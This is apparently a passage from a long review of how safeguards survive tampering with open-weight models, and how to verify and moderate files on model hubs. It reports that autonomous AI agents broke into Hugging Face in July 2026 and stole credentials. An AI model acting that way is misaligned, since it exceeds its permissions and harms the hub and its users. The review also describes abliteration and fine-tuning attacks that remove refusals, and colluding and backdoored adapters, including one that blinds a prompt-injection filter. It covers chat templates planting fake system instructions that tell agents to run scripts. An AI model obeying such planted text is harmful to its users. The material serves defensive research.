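The attack figures are also a best case for the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a prompt as a success if any of them worked. With one version chosen in advance, the success rate was still 58% against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, about the same as with no attack. Someone with the weights can try many edits, but then has to work out which answers are good.

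The paper is inconsistent about how well TAR holds up. On another set of harmful prompts, HarmBench, it gives success rates of both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack. In a later experiment, again on BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time and fine-tuning 50%, compared with 99% and 77% for the ordinary model. Kuo and colleagues trained these versions of TAR themselves, so a more careful build might do better. The evidence suggests that TAR gives some protection against both kinds of attack, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

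Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the training. By itself, this lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but had no effect on that of fine-tuning attacks. Combined with TAR, it lowered the rates to 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning. Defences of this type seem to help mainly against the attacks simulated in training, and an attacker can choose a different one.

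### Unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after pretraining. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains small adapters inside the model to leave its activations alone on harmless text and, on dangerous text, to turn them in a direction unrelated to the original, so that later parts of the model can't use them. A variant called latent adversarial training also disturbs the activations during training to draw out hidden knowledge, then trains the model not to produce whatever appears.

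O'Brien and colleagues applied both to a model with 6.9 billion weights. Before any tampering, the methods suppressed biological knowledge well and had little effect on general ability. But the protection from circuit breaking disappeared quickly with further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company could therefore remove it by accident. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial training has consistently reversed the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps. This suggests that the methods leave much of the knowledge in the weights and mostly make it hard to reach.

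### Filtering the pretraining data

The alternative is to keep the dangerous material out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for text related to biological threats. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using filtered data for some and unfiltered data for others.

The filter first checks each document for terms from a list that another language model compiled from 24,453 specialist documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in, so about 91% are handled with very little computation. A small classifier can then identify which of the rest are really about dangerous biology. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, over 8% of the total. They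 then trained the filtered models twice on a small part of the remaining text, so that all the models trained on the same amount.

The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on tests of the target subject and about as well on general tests. On questions without a list of options, the filtered models scored at the level of chance. O'Brien and colleagues then ran the 10,000-step attack using text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted it, lasting more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Training on harmless text did not restore any of the missing knowledge.

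The compute for this attack is still cheap, as the $136 estimate shows. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the greater obstacle. They say the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble something similar. Their estimate for the data assumes that no suitable collection is already public, and nobody has measured how the effort put into such a dataset affects the attack's success.

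Filtering's second weakness is that it doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it nearly as well as would be expected for their size. Circuit breaking blocked this, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model and gave it the relevant passage. An attacker who already has the right passage arguably gains little from a model that repeats it, though a model that could find and combine many passages would be more useful.

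These results come from the team that built the filter, and the models were fairly weak. They had no chat training, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard biology questions. That score overstates its knowledge, because always picking the longest answer gets 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess without reading them, but multiple-choice knowledge is still far from the ability to do laboratory work.

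OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, its open-weight model, was less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the company reused an existing filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After the company removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject, and the model could have learned the same facts from the half that remained. So a developer that says it filtered its data tells outsiders very little unless it also says what it removed and how it checked.

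### Why filtering suits facts better than habits

The evidence that filtering can also produce well-behaved models is much weaker. The idea is that a model that never reads abuse or instructions for crime may never produce them.

Maini and colleagues tried a broader approach called safety pretraining. They used classifiers to keep only safe text, rewrote unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, tagged harmful material, and included conversations in which the model refuses. They released versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, that used different combinations of these methods. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues removed a refusal direction from each version as it ran and gave it 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

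The version with all the ingredients still refused most of the harmful prompts after the attack. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused the most before the attack but lost many of its refusals. Adding either tags or refusal conversations made it more robust. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal training alone is the most fragile approach, although none of the six safety-pretraining versions they tested used it alone. The attack was probably not strong, since it had no effect on Alibaba's Qwen3, and other people have made many uncensored models from the Qwen family. The study also didn't measure general ability with a standard benchmark.

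O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini's models differently and got worse results. The filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of the unwanted behaviour could also elicit it. Maini's group and another had already found that models trained without toxic text could be easier to jailbreak in some ways. They suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

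O'Brien and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both sets of results, though they present it as speculation. A specialised fact, such as a particular laboratory method, is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that hasn't read them can't easily work it out from the rest of its training data. Rudeness or a willingness to help with anything requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from a handful of examples. Removing examples of such habits from the pretraining data therefore does little to stop an attacker from adding the habits later.

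The explanation also means a model can be safe in one respect and not the other. A model trained on filtered data that does not refuse requests may agree to help with a biological weapon and then give a vague or wrong answer, but still write a fraudulent email competently.

### Why hacking skills are harder to remove

Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering would work for hacking, because attack and defence depend on much of the same knowledge. Suppose a program crashes when somebody enters a very long name. To fix it, a programmer has to understand how the extra text overwrites other parts of memory. An attacker uses the same fact to take control of the program. A filter strict enough to remove this knowledge would also remove security advisories, textbooks and many ordinary bug reports, and the model would write less secure code as a result.

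Hacking also depends on general skills that developers want their models to have, such as reading unfamiliar code and trying one approach after another. Even a model trained on no text about attacks might work some of them out. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear when dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data.

Lost hacking knowledge is also probably easier to replace than lost biology knowledge, because the training data may take less work to produce. To increase gpt-oss's hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. Software can check whether the text is right, so nobody has to write expert answers for the model to copy. Checking a biology procedure may require weeks of laboratory work. However, nobody has run the equivalent of O'Brien and colleagues' experiment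 for hacking.

### Misleading whoever removes the safeguard

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals and tries to make the resulting model untrustworthy. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, trained models to behave normally before abliteration and to give fluent but wrong answers to dangerous questions after it.

Like TAR, the training simulates an attack and adjusts the original weights according to what the attacked model does. In the first stage, the attacked model learns to produce convincing procedures with one critical detail changed, such as a quantity or a temperature. In the second stage, it generates its own answers, another model judges them, and training favours the wrong ones. Separate penalties keep the unattacked model's refusals and harmless answers close to those of the original model.

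Training can tie a behaviour to an attack in this way. Russinovich showed this by teaching Qwen3-14B to produce a meaningless marker. When the training simulated abliteration, the marker appeared in 0.55% of answers before a real attack and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78% of answers before the attack and almost none afterwards.

He then tested the full method on eight models, using chemical and biological requests and making a new attack for each protected model. Seven met the targets he had set in advance. In those seven, 51–90% of answers after the attack contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. For the eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, the figure was 20%. The table shows four of the seven successful models. For the last column, an attacker collected 64 answers to each of 24 requests and combined the most common details.

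| Model | Flawed answers, unprotected | Flawed answers, protected | Requests with a fully usable procedure after 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | No valid measurement |

The Financial Times test of Llama and Gemma left open whether an uncensored model's dangerous answers are correct. The first column helps answer that question, and the results vary enormously by model. The last column shows that frequent wrong answers don't guarantee protection. If the errors differ each time but the correct answer keeps recurring, an attacker can find it by counting. Qwen3-14B tended to repeat the same false details, so counting often failed.

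The defence is also useless if the developer has published an unprotected copy of the same model, because an attacker can use that copy. It therefore suits new releases but can't protect models already on hubs. It also doesn't protect against jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights. In Russinovich's test, jailbreaks nearly always worked on the protected Qwen3-14B, and the answers were no more flawed than usual.

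Outside information weakens the protection considerably. Training the attacked Qwen3-14B on an unrelated uncensored model's answers to 100 requests cut the share of flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The share of critical details it got right rose from 16% to 38%, still short of the unprotected model's 53%. The repair failed when Russinovich used false answers instead, so the benefit came from the information in the answers. Training on harmless laboratory text made the answers vaguer but no more correct. An attacker who has another model that can supply the information may have little reason to repair this one.

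Before an attack, the protected models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics. Some were slightly less accurate on legitimate laboratory questions, and gpt-oss-20b gave a specific wrong value about five percentage points more often. The risk to people who later download a modified copy is more troubling. Many applications built on uncensored models look benign, and their users may not know that anybody removed the refusals. They could get confident falsehoods without warning, including on subjects outside chemistry and biology, because the effect spread to other requests for harmful procedures. A wrong procedure can also be more dangerous than a right one. An audit found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the protected models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of flawed outputs from unprotected ones.

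Russinovich therefore regards disclosure as necessary, but a warning on the original model card might never reach someone using a quantised copy of another person's derivative. The evidence for the defence comes from its inventor's own tests, which mostly used GPT-4.1 as the judge and did not include the adaptive fine-tuning attacks that had defeated earlier defences.

### Measuring what remains after tampering

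A developer can assume a safeguard will fail and measure what the model can do without it, rather than ask how long the safeguard lasts. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who has technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't afford to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. First they rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, using a web browser and expert data for the biology training.

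Refusal rates are a poor guide to the risk of open weights, as one result shows. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but after the hostile training it scored above the human experts. It remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even with data made for that purpose.

The trained model did slightly better than OpenAI's closed o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and worse on the other three. It was about level with o3 on tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It remained behind o3 in hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with open models. They had not given the rival open models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably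 overstates how much gpt-oss added.

This test is stronger than most because it specifies an attacker with a large budget, but the developer ran it on its own model. The result also dates from 2025. The o3 model is no longer near the frontier, and anyone can apply newer training methods to the weights OpenAI published then. The result therefore isn't a permanent upper limit on what gpt-oss can do, and it isn't evidence about later models such as GLM-5.3.

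Few developers had reported anything similar. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software to test models with their safeguards removed, found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were running comprehensive tests of this kind. It notes that Meta generally gave no figures for dangerous capabilities in its Llama models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

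Most tests also focus on fine-tuning, but people upload merged and quantised models to hubs too. Casper and colleagues say researchers have yet to study those changes as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. A safeguard that survived 10,000 steps of training could still fail when somebody averages the model with another one.

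## How to tell whether a downloaded file is what it claims to be

A safeguard built into a model's weights only helps people who have those weights. Someone who downloads a model from a hub needs to know who published the file, whether anyone has changed it since, which model its maker started from, and how it behaves. A good answer to one of these questions does little to settle the others.

A repository's page is weak evidence of what its files contain. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a malicious repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter among the most popular on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's name imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, its model card was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, and it contained a script that installed data-stealing software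 on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours and 667 likes, but suspected that someone had inflated both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy.

### What a hash, a signature and a declared base model prove

A hash is a short code that software calculates from every byte of a file. The most common kind, SHA-256, is 64 characters long. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. So if the hash of a downloaded file matches the one its publisher announced, the download is identical to the file the publisher hashed.

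The announced hash has to come from somewhere an attacker doesn't control. If an attacker replaces both a model and the hash displayed beside it, the two will still match. A hash from the developer's own website, or one the user wrote down last year, is better evidence.

A digital signature also connects the file to a publisher. The publisher keeps a secret number, the private key, and gives everyone a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes, even if the file arrived through another site. The user still has to know whose key it is. Whoever ran Open-OSS could have made a key and used it to produce valid signatures for the malicious files.

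The declared base model is only a claim by the publisher, though part of it may be easy to check. Lelle (2026) points out in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that users can verify the weights of a public base model against published versions by hash. But someone who downloads an adapter for that model can't independently verify what data its maker used or how the training went.

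| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to a known one | Who made the known file, and whether it is safe |
| Valid signature | Someone with a particular key signed this file | Whose key it is, and whether that person is honest or careful |
| Declared base model | What the publisher claims to have started from | Whether the claim is true, and what changed afterwards |
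| Behavioural test | What the model did on the prompts in the test | What it does on other prompts |

Quantised copies are harder to check because quantisation changes the bytes, so the copy's hash can't match the original's even if the redistributor converted the file properly. The redistributor can sign the copy, but that proves only who supplied it. The user still has to trust the conversion or repeat it.

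### A correctly signed adapter that removes refusals

Signing an adapter doesn't make it safe to use. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, built adapters that seem harmless and useful individually but suppress a model's refusals when a user loads the whole set. The model then complies with harmful requests in ordinary wording, without a secret phrase or jailbreak.

Suppose a company downloads two such adapters, A and B, with valid signatures from a publisher it knows. It tests each one separately on its safety-tuned model, and the model still refuses harmful requests. The company then loads both, making the weights W + D_A + D_B, and the model stops refusing most of those requests. Both signatures are still valid because neither file has changed, but the publisher never signed the combination. If the publisher got the adapters from someone else, it may not have known about the problem.

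A hub would struggle to test for this in advance. Twenty adapters make 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets, and Ding concludes that checking every combination is computationally intractable. The company's task is much easier because it only needs to test the combination it plans to run, though it would have to repeat the test whenever it adds an adapter.

### Harmful code and harmful weights

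Harmful weights affect what a model writes or draws, so they do damage only when a person or another program acts on the output. Harmful code can act on the computer directly, so it might steal passwords from someone who opens the file but never prompts the model. Deleting the model stops the bad answers but may not remove a program that has already installed itself.

The older way to put code in a model file was through pickle, a format for saving Python objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens it, and ReversingLabs, a security company, found malware on Hugging Face that exploited this. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a crude recent example. The supposed Qwen2 model consisted only of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which contained no real weights and gave an attacker remote control of the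 computer. It was online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet finished its check. Nobody else seems to have confirmed this researcher's account, but the file size alone should have made a downloader suspicious, because even a small language model normally takes up hundreds of megabytes.

Safetensors, a newer format, holds weights without any code that runs on loading. GGUF, the usual format for quantised copies, is also meant to hold data, not executable code. But a model in either format usually comes with a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Model software runs this template before every answer. The template usually can't run commands on the computer, but it can add instructions that the user doesn't see. These can change the model's behaviour even if the weights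 are exactly as the developer released them.

Templates are fairly easy to inspect because they are readable text. Pillar Security, a company that researches these attacks, counted more than 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 88% used GGUF, and around 2,600 had distinct chat templates. A hub could manage to read a few thousand short programs. The company thinks the main obstacle is that people don't yet treat templates as code that matters for security.

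### The malware found in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, a researcher at Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five with malicious files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) attributes them to two uploaders, Mir2k and timdedid. The names of at least four of the five described the model as uncensored or abliterated. Mir2k called one "Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF", which sounds like the work of huihui-ai, a prolific maker of uncensored models.

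Mir2k had added a Windows remote-control program to the end of two model files, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models ignores anything there, so the models worked normally and the program stayed inactive. On 26 November, Mir2k changed the chat templates to include an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would unpack and start the hidden program.

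The three timdedid models contained no such program. Their templates targeted AI agents, which can run commands on a user's behalf. When a message contained certain words, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. A person using the same model only for conversation would have been in much less danger.

In all five cases, the attack was in the template or the extra bytes, not in the weights, so someone who studied only the weights would have missed the malware. Abliteration may also have removed the models' refusals, but the repositories advertised that. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights.

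The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for Hong Kong's HK01, says the total had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face took them down on the 29th. Despite the title of Düzgün's article, these are counts of downloads, not victims, and Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people could have been affected. Many downloaders probably never ran the command, and some must have downloaded their copy before Mir2k changed the templates.

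The scan found malicious files in five of 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 655,000. That rate is reassuring about this kind of malware, but it doesn't measure how many models are unsafe. The scan counted only files that were still online, and Düzgün's tool checks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights. The safetensors format would have prevented half of Mir2k's method, since its loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end, but a safetensors model can still come with a malicious template.

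The template change also shows a weakness in relying on the publisher's identity. Mir2k owned the repositories and made the change openly, so a signature from Mir2k would have been valid before and after it. Someone who had requested an exact earlier version would have kept the old template, although the file would still have contained the dormant program.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the timdedid files on Ollama on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Ollama's page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen didn't need to download the model, because Ollama listed its SHA-256 hash, which matched the malicious file's. Searching by hash is a very good way to find known files on other sites and under new names, but an uploader can defeat it by changing one byte.

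### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A hub can also supply altered files if an attacker breaks into its servers. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset, which exploited flaws in the software that processes datasets and ran code on one of the company's machines. From there, the agents stole credentials and reached other internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own.

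Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to The Indian Express. It was still investigating whether the intruders had taken customer or partner data. It fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and brought in outside specialists.

The company's statement is meaningful because it had detailed records of the attack, with more than 17,000 logged events. But the company was describing its own breach while the investigation continued, and finding no evidence of tampering is weaker than checking every file and finding it unchanged. Users who had saved a model's hash before July could check that model themselves. Most people don't save hashes, which is a good reason to use signatures. An intruder who controlled the hub might be able to replace a model and its displayed hash, but couldn't produce the developer's signature without the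 developer's private key. This protection would fail if the developer kept the key on the hub.

### Backdoors in shared adapters

An adapter can pass all these checks and still contain behaviour its maker hid. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), at Rice University and Samsung, gave an early demonstration in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, work later called LoRATK. They made two adapters for Llama-2-7B, one for coding and one for mathematics, and trained each to mention Amazon when a user asked about OpenAI. The coding adapter did this in 85% of its answers to such questions and the mathematics adapter in 92.5%, compared with none for clean versions.

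Their scores on the advertised skills hardly changed. The coding adapter scored 19.4% on a programming test, against 19.8% for the clean version, and the mathematics scores were 29.9% and 30.2% respectively. A user who tested only those skills would have had no reason to suspect anything. The model and methods are now old, but later researchers have got more reliable results with more worrying targets.

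Lelle put a backdoor in an adapter that turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a security filter, which labels incoming prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The filter labeled all 60 malicious test prompts as harmless when they began with a hidden phrase. Without the phrase, it caught 91.7% of them, the same share as a clean adapter. The owner's accuracy tests would therefore have looked normal, even though anyone who knew the phrase could have bypassed the filter.

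The attack was less consistent on another model family. Of three backdoored adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, two let through at least 88% of malicious prompts containing the phrase, but the third let through only 30%. Li and colleagues also tested a method for carrying a backdoor from one language to another. Earlier researchers had reported that it worked nearly perfectly on larger models, but it failed entirely on models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

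Image adapters can hide backdoors too. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When LoRA Betrays*, made adapters that drew a car when asked for a car, but a cat, dog or plane when asked for "a cool car". This worked 99.8% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL 1.0, with 5,000 triggered images for each target. Training an adapter on the same mixture of pictures without their method worked only about 5% of the time, so the attack needed a method designed for it. In a second experiment, adapters for artistic styles produced nudity, violence and other disturbing pictures in response to a common phrase, succeeding 75% to 88% of the time.

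Because the trigger is made of ordinary words, a user could set it off by accident. That makes the backdoor more likely to be discovered after release, but it could also expose people who don't know about it to disturbing images. Combining adapters, as image makers often do, weakened the effect but did not remove it. With four backdoored object adapters loaded together, the success rate was still 91.6%.

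Lyu and colleagues suggest looking for pairs of phrases that become much less similar to the model once an adapter is applied. The base model treats "car" and "cool car" as similar, and a clean adapter should change that only slightly, but their backdoored adapter sharply reduced the similarity. They did not measure how many backdoored adapters this test would catch or how many clean ones it would flag. An inspector would also have to guess which phrases to compare.

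### Signing tools and their limits

Signing every file in a repository is better than signing only the weights. Signing software can hash each file, put the hashes in a list and sign the list, so any later change to a weight, template or configuration file makes the check fail. If the publisher signs only the weights, someone who controls the download can add a malicious template without invalidating the signature.

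Even a complete signature doesn't show that the files are current. If a developer finds a serious fault in a released model and publishes a corrected version, the signature on the faulty version will still be valid. Users therefore need a recent list of approved versions as well as the key. They also need a way to find out if someone steals the key, because a thief's signatures look the same as the owner's.

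Signing is still worth doing because it takes little effort and shows definitively whether a file has changed since publication. It would be most useful for popular official models that users download from other sites. It is much less useful for adapters from anonymous makers with no reputation, because their signatures would mainly show that two files came from the same unknown person.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

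When both sets of weights are available, a user can check whether a model was fine-tuned from its declared base by subtracting one set from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by much less than their size, as in the earlier two-by-two example. Two models trained from different random starting weights should differ by amounts as large as the weights themselves, even if they have the same structure and similar abilities.

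A dishonest publisher can disguise a model's relationship to the original. Many of the units inside a language model can change places without affecting its output, as long as their connections move with them. For example, if the publisher swaps the rows (0.50, −0.20) and (0.10, 0.80) of a matrix, subtracting the original matrix gives (−0.40, 1.00) and (0.40, −1.00), a difference that makes the two models look unrelated. If the publisher also makes the matching swap in the next matrix, the model still computes the same answers. A better test has to match up the units first or compare properties that don't depend on their order.

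Comparing weights also can't reveal some kinds of inheritance. A developer can train a new model on another model's answers, so that the new model copies some of the other's behavior without sharing any of its weights. And when a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can't subtract its weights from another model's. They can compare the two models' answers to many prompts, but similar answers may come from either shared weights or similar training data.

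A successful test of descent is useful for checking licences and correcting a false model card, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe. An abliterated copy of Llama would pass because it is descended from Llama.

### Reading what a weight difference changed

Once someone knows the true parent, subtracting its weights from the downloaded model's may show what kind of change the maker made. Abliteration removes the same direction from many matrices, so the difference should have a rank close to one in each matrix. If the model card describes the change as medical training but the difference looks like this, the user has good reason to question the description. Rounding in a quantised copy can hide the pattern.

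Larger changes are harder to interpret. Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest that there is no separate "safety" part that an inspector could find missing. Mixing abliteration with a lot of ordinary training could also make the simple pattern harder to see.

Adapters are easier to check because the file contains only the changes to the base model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers that describe the size of its changes and how far a few strong directions dominate them. They expected backdoors to leave unusually concentrated changes because a backdoor often links one trigger to one response. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, they trained a detector on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector then correctly classified all 100 new adapters it was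 tested on, half of them harmless and half backdoored.

That is a strong result for a check that doesn't run the model or need to know the trigger. However, the new backdoors used the same two types of trigger as the training set, and the researchers assumed the attacker doesn't try to fool the detector. A perfect score on 50 adapters is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. Even a small error rate matters on a hub with hundreds of thousands of adapters. If 200,000 of them are harmless and the detector wrongly flags 1%, somebody has to investigate 2,000 false alarms, probably many more than there are real backdoors.

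Lelle's experiments give a more direct reason for caution. Lelle tested a different measure, based on how unevenly the changes were spread over the parts of an adapter. It also separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, but on the 7-billion-weight version its score fell from 1.0 to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The random numbers used at the start of training affected the measure more than the backdoor did. The test on the larger model had only four clean adapters, so 0.65 is a rough figure, but none of the related measures Lelle tried scored above 0.70. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues didn't test a model that large, so it's unclear whether their detector would also fail at that size.

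Weight inspection can also help with repair. When Liu and colleagues removed one group of layers from their mathematics adapter, the rate of hidden Amazon answers fell from 92.5% to 35%, while the adapter's mathematics score stayed about the same. They already knew the trigger, so they could see that the repair had only partly worked. A user who suspects an adapter but doesn't know the trigger would find it much harder to tell whether a repair had worked.

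### Behavioural tests

Of these checks, only behavioural tests directly measure what the user cares about. They can show whether a model still refuses harmful requests, even if the file's origin is unknown. But they can miss a backdoor, because it may depend on words the tester never tries. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take about 4,000 years.

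Testers can improve their chances of finding a trained backdoor because it often responds to more than its exact trigger. Lelle put various phrases in front of prompts and recorded how often the adapter's verdict changed. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test separated every backdoored adapter from the clean ones in a group of 34. When none did, it still caught 83–87% of the backdoored ones with no false alarms. The same thresholds worked on the 7-billion-weight model, where the weight measure had failed.

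Phrases that shared a distinctive word with the trigger set off the backdoor 96% of the time on average, but phrases of the same form without that word did so only 17% of the time. With another trigger, made of common words, one of the test's two measures failed completely. This filter also gives only two possible answers, so a changed answer is easy to notice. A backdoor in a chat model could be much subtler, such as one that makes the model give slightly worse security advice to one company's customers.

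Quantisation can also activate hidden behaviour. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack in which a model looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves after quantisation. The attack worked on three popular language models and nine types of GGUF quantisation. Someone could test the full-precision model thoroughly, convert it honestly and still end up with a harmful model.

For a widely used model, the safest course is usually to get the weights from the developer, check the hash or signature, and quantise them oneself, which removes the need to trust a redistributor. The quantised copy still needs testing, because the developer could have planted an attack in the original that quantisation activates.

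## What model hubs forbid, remove and leave up

A downloader who checks a file protects only the computer it is going to, whereas a hub can protect everyone who hasn't downloaded the file yet. But the hub's staff first have to decide which models are bad enough to act against.

In an early moderation case, Hugging Face had to decide in 2022 whether to keep hosting a model called GPT-4chan. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made it by tuning an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board. He used it to post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to the hub. Three days later Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote that he did not support the experiment, but he was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features for running it with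 one click. The company had no content policy for such a case, and its staff eventually blocked access completely.

One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale treat models as both tools and content, which is why they find hubs harder to govern than social media. A generative model can memorise text or pictures from its training data, and a hub could judge that material much as it would judge an uploaded file. The harm a tool does depends on how people use it after downloading it, which the hub can't see.

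### What a hub can do to a model

Under Hugging Face's content policy, staff may respond to a report by asking the uploader to change the model, taking it out of the rankings, tagging it as "Not for All Audiences", restricting interactions, disabling or removing it, or suspending or closing the account. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes this list in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. Hugging Face also scans files, and publishers can gate their own repositories.

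| Action | Effect on the hub | Effect on copies people already have |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nobody can download the model from that page | None, and anyone with a copy can upload it again |
| Gating | New visitors must log in and accept conditions | None |
| Warning label | Visitors to the page see the label | None, because the label is on the page and not in the weights |
| Lower ranking | Fewer people come across the model, but a direct link still works | None |
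| Account ban | The account's models can all disappear, including harmless ones | None, and copies in other accounts stay online |
| Scanning | Visitors can see a warning before they download | None, unless the owner looks up the result and deletes the file |

If a program downloads its model from the hub during installation, deleting that model makes new installations fail until the developer finds another source.

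Some of these actions are weaker than they sound. According to the policy text that ConductAtlas archived, the hub's trending list depends on how many likes a model has received in the past few days. Taking a model off the list therefore affects only people who browse it. Scanning serves a different purpose from moderation. A partner company, Protect AI, scans models for malicious code, according to eSafety Commissioner's *Hugging Face*, the Australian online safety regulator's page on the hub. This protects the downloader's computer from the file but doesn't identify a model that will write malicious code for the downloader to use on somebody else.

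Reporting a model can also be awkward. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository with the site's button opens a public discussion. That works well enough for a broken file, but a woman who uses the button to report an adapter made from her photographs would draw attention to it.

### What Hugging Face forbids

The content policy has the date 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records no change to it up to the last capture on 21 October 2026. The clauses on hacking are in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* and those on abuse and privacy in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Together they forbid:

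- content whose purpose is to harm computer systems, stop them working or get "unauthorized access" to them
- content that tries to spread malicious code or to produce it
- sexual content that people use for harassment or bullying, or create without explicit consent, and any sexual content involving minors
- terrorist content, and content that glorifies violence, suffering or humiliation
- harassment, hate speech and other content that harms individuals or groups
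- other people's private information, and material that infringes intellectual property
- abuse of the hub itself, such as mining cryptocurrency on it or rewarding people for likes.

None of these clauses mentions removing a model's refusals. The closest is a separate duty, apparently aimed at users in Australia, to minimise the risk that content they upload "could be used to generate" child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Unlike the hacking clause, this duty applies whether or not the model was designed for that purpose. In the Financial Times test, a modified Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse, so an Australian who uploads an abliterated model without first testing whether it generates such material may well be in breach.

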